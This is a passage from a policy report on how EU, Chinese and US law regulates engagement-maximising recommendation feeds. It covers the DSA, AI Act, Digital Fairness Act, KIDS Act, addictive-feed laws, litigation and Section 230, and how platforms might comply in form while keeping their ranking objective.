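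Dittmer, whose article draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok, blames the DSA's slow progress on its reliance on companies' own reports. Regulators have to prove that a company fell short of standards that nobody has defined precisely. She proposes binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet.

### Can a law choose the objective?

A law that regulates objectives must first specify which ones are acceptable. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists sixteen objectives that may guide a platform's recommendations. The first, independent advice, is the benchmark, and the other fifteen may lead a platform to depart from it.

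| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate value for the platform | Earning from other firms' sales; promoting its own offers; extracting more from end users; sponsored recommendations; creating space for advertising; learning preferences |
| Future value for the platform | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making users dependent on its ecosystem; preserving its position as a gateway |
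| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Impulse can serve several entries besides engagement. A feed that keeps people watching can show more advertisements, and an impulsive purchase earns the same commission as a considered one. A ban on maximising engagement could therefore leave b in place under another name.

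Outsiders also can't easily tell which objective a company is pursuing. A company might use autoplay, for example, to lengthen sessions, sell more advertising or learn people's tastes faster. Franck and Peitz discuss the difficulty of inferring an objective from a design, and whether regulators should act while some uncertainty about the objective remains.

Franck and Peitz mainly discuss the Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own products and services more favourably than those of others, and Article 13 forbids it to use design to get around the rules. Franck and Peitz conclude that the Act protects certain user choices and access rights but doesn't regulate the power to recommend as such. A gatekeeper could rank the most compulsive clips first without breaching Article 6(5), as long as it treated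 its own clips and its rivals' alike.

China has a more direct rule. Since March 2022, Article 8 of its provisions on recommendation algorithms has prohibited models that induce users to become addicted or to spend excessively. As written, this comes close to forbidding an exploitative objective. Companies must also review their algorithms regularly and let users switch off personalised recommendations.

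The prohibition doesn't seem to have ended the pursuit of viewing time. The method that Cai and colleagues published in 2023, after the rule took effect, made watch time Kuaishou's main objective, and Kuaishou fully launched it. This may well have been lawful, because long viewing isn't the same as addiction. But if maximising watch time is allowed, the rule restricts the objective much less than its wording suggests. The provisions also cap fines at 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, although Chinese authorities can put pressure on companies in other ways.

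The EU's proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. According to Martin, officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Much of the provision's effect will depend on how the final text and the courts treat "solely". A platform that added a survey-based satisfaction score would no longer be relying solely on engagement, even if the score's weight were so small that it hardly ever changed the order of two videos.

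### Manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains what looks like a ban on exploitation. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations, so it covers recommenders that learn from data. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited two practices that might apply to a feed:

- using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made
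- exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in order to distort behaviour, or with that effect

Both prohibitions apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 defines the first practice using a counterfactual, much as this report defines b. The article also covers distortion that nobody intended, as does the definition of an exploitative objective.

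The remaining conditions exclude most of what a feed does. Ranking a clip first isn't subliminal, and it isn't clear that a model trained on clicks uses a "purposefully" manipulative technique when it learns to recommend cliffhangers. The harm from any single recommendation is also tiny. A plausible case would need a pattern, such as a recommender that detected signs of an eating disorder in teenagers and showed them diet videos because this kept them watching longer. Ordinary wasted evenings probably don't meet the requirement of significant harm.

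### Restricting the data

Some laws restrict a recommender's use of personal data without regulating its objective. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour). In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to reach, and to keep it on once they had chosen it. Bits of Freedom, the campaign group that sued, had complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed.

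Australia's proposed opt-out from algorithmic feeds takes a similar approach. New York and California go further for minors, with laws passed in 2024 that forbid platforms to give under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, an addictive feed selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device, other than the accounts they follow or the searches they make. New York's law was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completed detailed rules, and a draft of those rules appeared in September 2025.

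The trade association NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left the restrictions on feeds in place but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own challenges two months later.

Under these laws, a feed can count as an "addictive feed" without being addictive, because the definition apparently depends on whether the feed uses information about the user. It would apparently cover a recommender that asked teenagers which videos they were glad to have seen and ranked videos by their answers, but not a feed that showed every teenager the same hundred most compulsive videos.

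Limiting data makes it harder for a platform to find each person's particular weakness, such as gambling for one user and celebrity gossip for another. But it doesn't protect people from content that nearly everyone finds hard to resist. In the three-item example, C gets the most engagement from both impulsive and ordinary users, so a platform that ranked by engagement would show C to everyone, with or without personal data. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which reduced use a good deal in the company trials without clearly making people better off.

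### The interface and the Digital Fairness Act

Article 25 of the DSA prohibits online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples are "dark patterns", such as repeatedly asking for the same decision or making a service harder to leave than to join. Its general wording might also cover autoplay. But the article excludes practices already covered by EU laws on unfair commercial practices and data protection, which leaves its scope uncertain.

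The Commission published a broader proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026 (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). It would apply to social media, video platforms, online shops, streaming services, booking sites and games, according to The Brussels Times (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). The European Parliament had called for legislation on addictive design in December 2023 (European Parliament, *Digital Fairness Act* page). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

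The most important change for feeds concerns what counts as a "transactional decision", which consumer law protects. People usually associate the term with buying something, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that the draft explicitly includes the decision to go on using a service. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Under existing law, a practice materially distorts behaviour if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to one they would not otherwise have made.

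Together, these provisions could make it unlawful to keep people watching past the point where they would have stopped. Of the EU rules discussed here, they come closest to the definition of b, and they don't require significant harm. But they govern interfaces, and companies will surely argue that the order of videos in a feed is content rather than interface.

The outcome will also depend on what kind of consumer the courts have in mind. EU consumer law traditionally judges practices by their effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This consumer sounds like the reflective self, who would close the app. In its *Compass Banca* judgment of November 2024, however, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a think-tank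 report, says the benchmark does not need to be fundamentally revised and suggests writing the recent case law into the new Act's recitals.

The draft also widens the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people whose judgement a misfortune or other circumstance has impaired. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) shows that the text requires the circumstance to be grave, so being tired at one in the morning probably wouldn't qualify.

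### A right to an off switch

The draft is more cautious about addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes Article 17, which covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies could keep these features but would largely have to let people turn them off. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable them by default but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in.

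The default matters a great deal if people change settings at the rates Meta found for its control for hiding like counts. Suppose that turning a feature off cuts a user's average b from 0.30 to 0.10. If 0.72% of users turn it off, the average over all users falls by about half a percent. If the feature is off by default and 35% leave it off, the average falls by 23%. The shares would differ for autoplay, but probably not by enough to make an off switch as effective as having it off by default.

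Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the choices tiresome and the public blamed the law. She also asks whether a company could defend a manipulative feature by pointing to its off switch, a point the draft leaves unclear.

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the whole package would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* cites a 2024 Commission estimate that harmful online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year in total. The estimate of harm prevented is larger than this earlier estimate of all harm, perhaps because the earlier one was a minimum or counted fewer kinds of harm.

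Even if all €13.7 billion were lost time, valued at €10 an hour, it would be only about three hours per person a year. The phone limits in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song saved participants the equivalent of more than 130 hours a year. So either the Commission values time very cautiously or it doesn't expect the off switches to change much. Any estimate of lost time also has to separate unwanted viewing from the rest, which requires an estimate of b.

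National authorities would need to be able to fine companies at least 4% of their turnover in the countries concerned. For widespread infringements, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) links this power to a separate reform of enforcement. Article 29 would forbid conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force.

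### Suing over the harm

In the United States, people who say a feed harmed them have sued the companies that run it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. The jury awarded her $6 million, half in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for the larger share. Both companies said they would appeal.

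The sum is trivial for them, but thousands of similar claims were pending. Liability has an advantage over the European rules because the company has to work out which changes would reduce the harm. But it is limited, because a jury can identify one severely harmed person, while most of b consists of small regrets that nobody would sue over.

The plaintiff's lawyers focused on the design of the apps because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Companies argue that choosing which posts to show, and to whom, is what a publisher does. Plaintiffs reply that infinite scroll would be just as compelling with different posts.

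Courts have disagreed about this. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court in California, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young users and misled the public about the dangers. A year later, the judge let much of the case proceed, including the deception claims, but held that Section 230 blocked claims over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The states therefore had more success challenging what Meta had said about its features than challenging the features most closely connected to b, which received the most protection.

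Martin mentions a recent settlement between TikTok and Alabama, which EU officials consider less far-reaching than their own case because it doesn't address the recommender in as much depth.

### Is a ranking speech?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles and orders posts according to its own standards. A law that told Facebook which posts to favour would therefore face the same constitutional objections as a law that told a newspaper what to print. But the majority expressly did not decide whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online.

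On this reasoning, a feed that ranks purely by predicted clicks has the weakest claim to protection, because it reflects no view about what is worth seeing. A platform that adds quality scores or demotes clickbait has a better claim. The law could protect platforms that exercise judgement and leave states free to restrict purely exploitative ones. It could also encourage companies to add a token content standard to an engagement formula so they can call the result editorial.

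The two defences are also hard to combine. If a ranking is the platform's own speech, it's hard to see why Section 230, which covers what other people say, should protect it. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted this argument in August 2024 and let a lawsuit proceed over TikTok's recommendation of a deadly "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl. Six months later, another appeals court took the opposite view in a case about Facebook's algorithm. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, a company's risk of liability will depend partly on where someone sues.

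### Reasons for restraint

Opponents of further rules have some good arguments. The evidence for harm from ranking is uneven, and the average effects on well-being that platforms have measured are small. A law that applies to everyone because a few are seriously harmed will inconvenience many people who enjoy their feeds. It may also make feeds worse. Chronological feeds gave untrustworthy sources a larger share of views in Facebook's trials, and limits on personal data could stop platforms from using the survey answers that have improved rankings elsewhere.

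Terms such as "addictive" and "manipulative" are also hard to apply to borderline cases. An official would have to decide whether the chess viewer's nightly hour was a hobby or a compulsion, and the four standards lead to different answers. Companies facing fines of 6% of turnover may respond to this uncertainty by removing anything absorbing, including things people value. Laws that protect only minors require some way of checking users' ages, which may mean collecting sensitive data from adults too.

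Others object to the number of overlapping laws. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* discusses whether the new Act is needed or would duplicate existing law, and CERRE prefers to use "fairness by design" to interpret existing duties rather than add a new one. PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* reports that the US government has criticised EU enforcement as censorship and threatened tariffs. The charge of censorship fits the TikTok case poorly because officials did not ask for any videos to be removed, but showing people a lawful subject less often does affect who gets heard.

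On the other side, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. The theoretical work partly supports this argument, since neither competition nor the fear of losing users reliably stops exploitation, but it does not show that any particular law would do better. The objections are more persuasive against outright bans on a type of feed or data than against a duty to measure how a feed affects people.

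### Complying without changing the objective

Most of these rules leave room for a company to satisfy the wording and go on ranking by a + b:

| Rule | What it could do to b | How a company could comply and keep its objective |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 27 | Nothing directly | State that it ranks by engagement |
| DSA Article 38; New York and California laws | Make it harder to target personal weaknesses | Rank by what is compelling for everyone, or obtain parents' consent |
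| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | Reduce it where it causes serious harm | Report how many people use its safety tools |
| AI Act Article 5 | Remove extreme cases | Argue that no single recommendation causes significant harm |
| Digital Fairness Act Article 17 (proposed) | Reduce it for people who use the switch | Leave every feature on by default |
| KIDS Act (proposed) | Reduce it for children, if other signals count for enough | Add another signal with a tiny weight |
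| China's Article 8 | Prohibit the worst of it | Argue that long viewing isn't addiction |
| Liability in US courts | Make severe harm expensive | Add warnings and pay occasional damages |

Regulators can close some of these gaps by demanding better evidence. The DSA already allows the Commission to request internal documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to explain its algorithms. In the TikTok case, officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. That is believable for repetition, which an investigator can count from outside the company. Outside observation would not be enough to estimate b, because an investigator who sees only the videos can't tell which ones the viewer later regretted.

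Records of past decisions would be especially useful. A regulator could ask for every ranking change in the past two years that improved survey answers or reduced complaints, along with its effect on sessions and the reason the company launched or rejected it. If a company had repeatedly rejected such changes because sessions fell, as Facebook did with the first version of "P(Bad for the World)", these records would be more reliable evidence of its priorities than its published terms. Data from long-running control groups would show whether the safeguards that were launched had any effect.

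A regulator could also use a simple test to check whether an order to change the objective has worked. Suppose TikTok had to stop using viewing time and replaced it with a prediction of whether people finish a video. The regulator could take a random sample of past requests, have the old and new systems rank the same candidate videos, and compare the lists. If nearly every video stayed in the same place, the new signal would have changed little in practice. If the lists differed, the regulator would still have to ask some of the users which one they preferred the next day.
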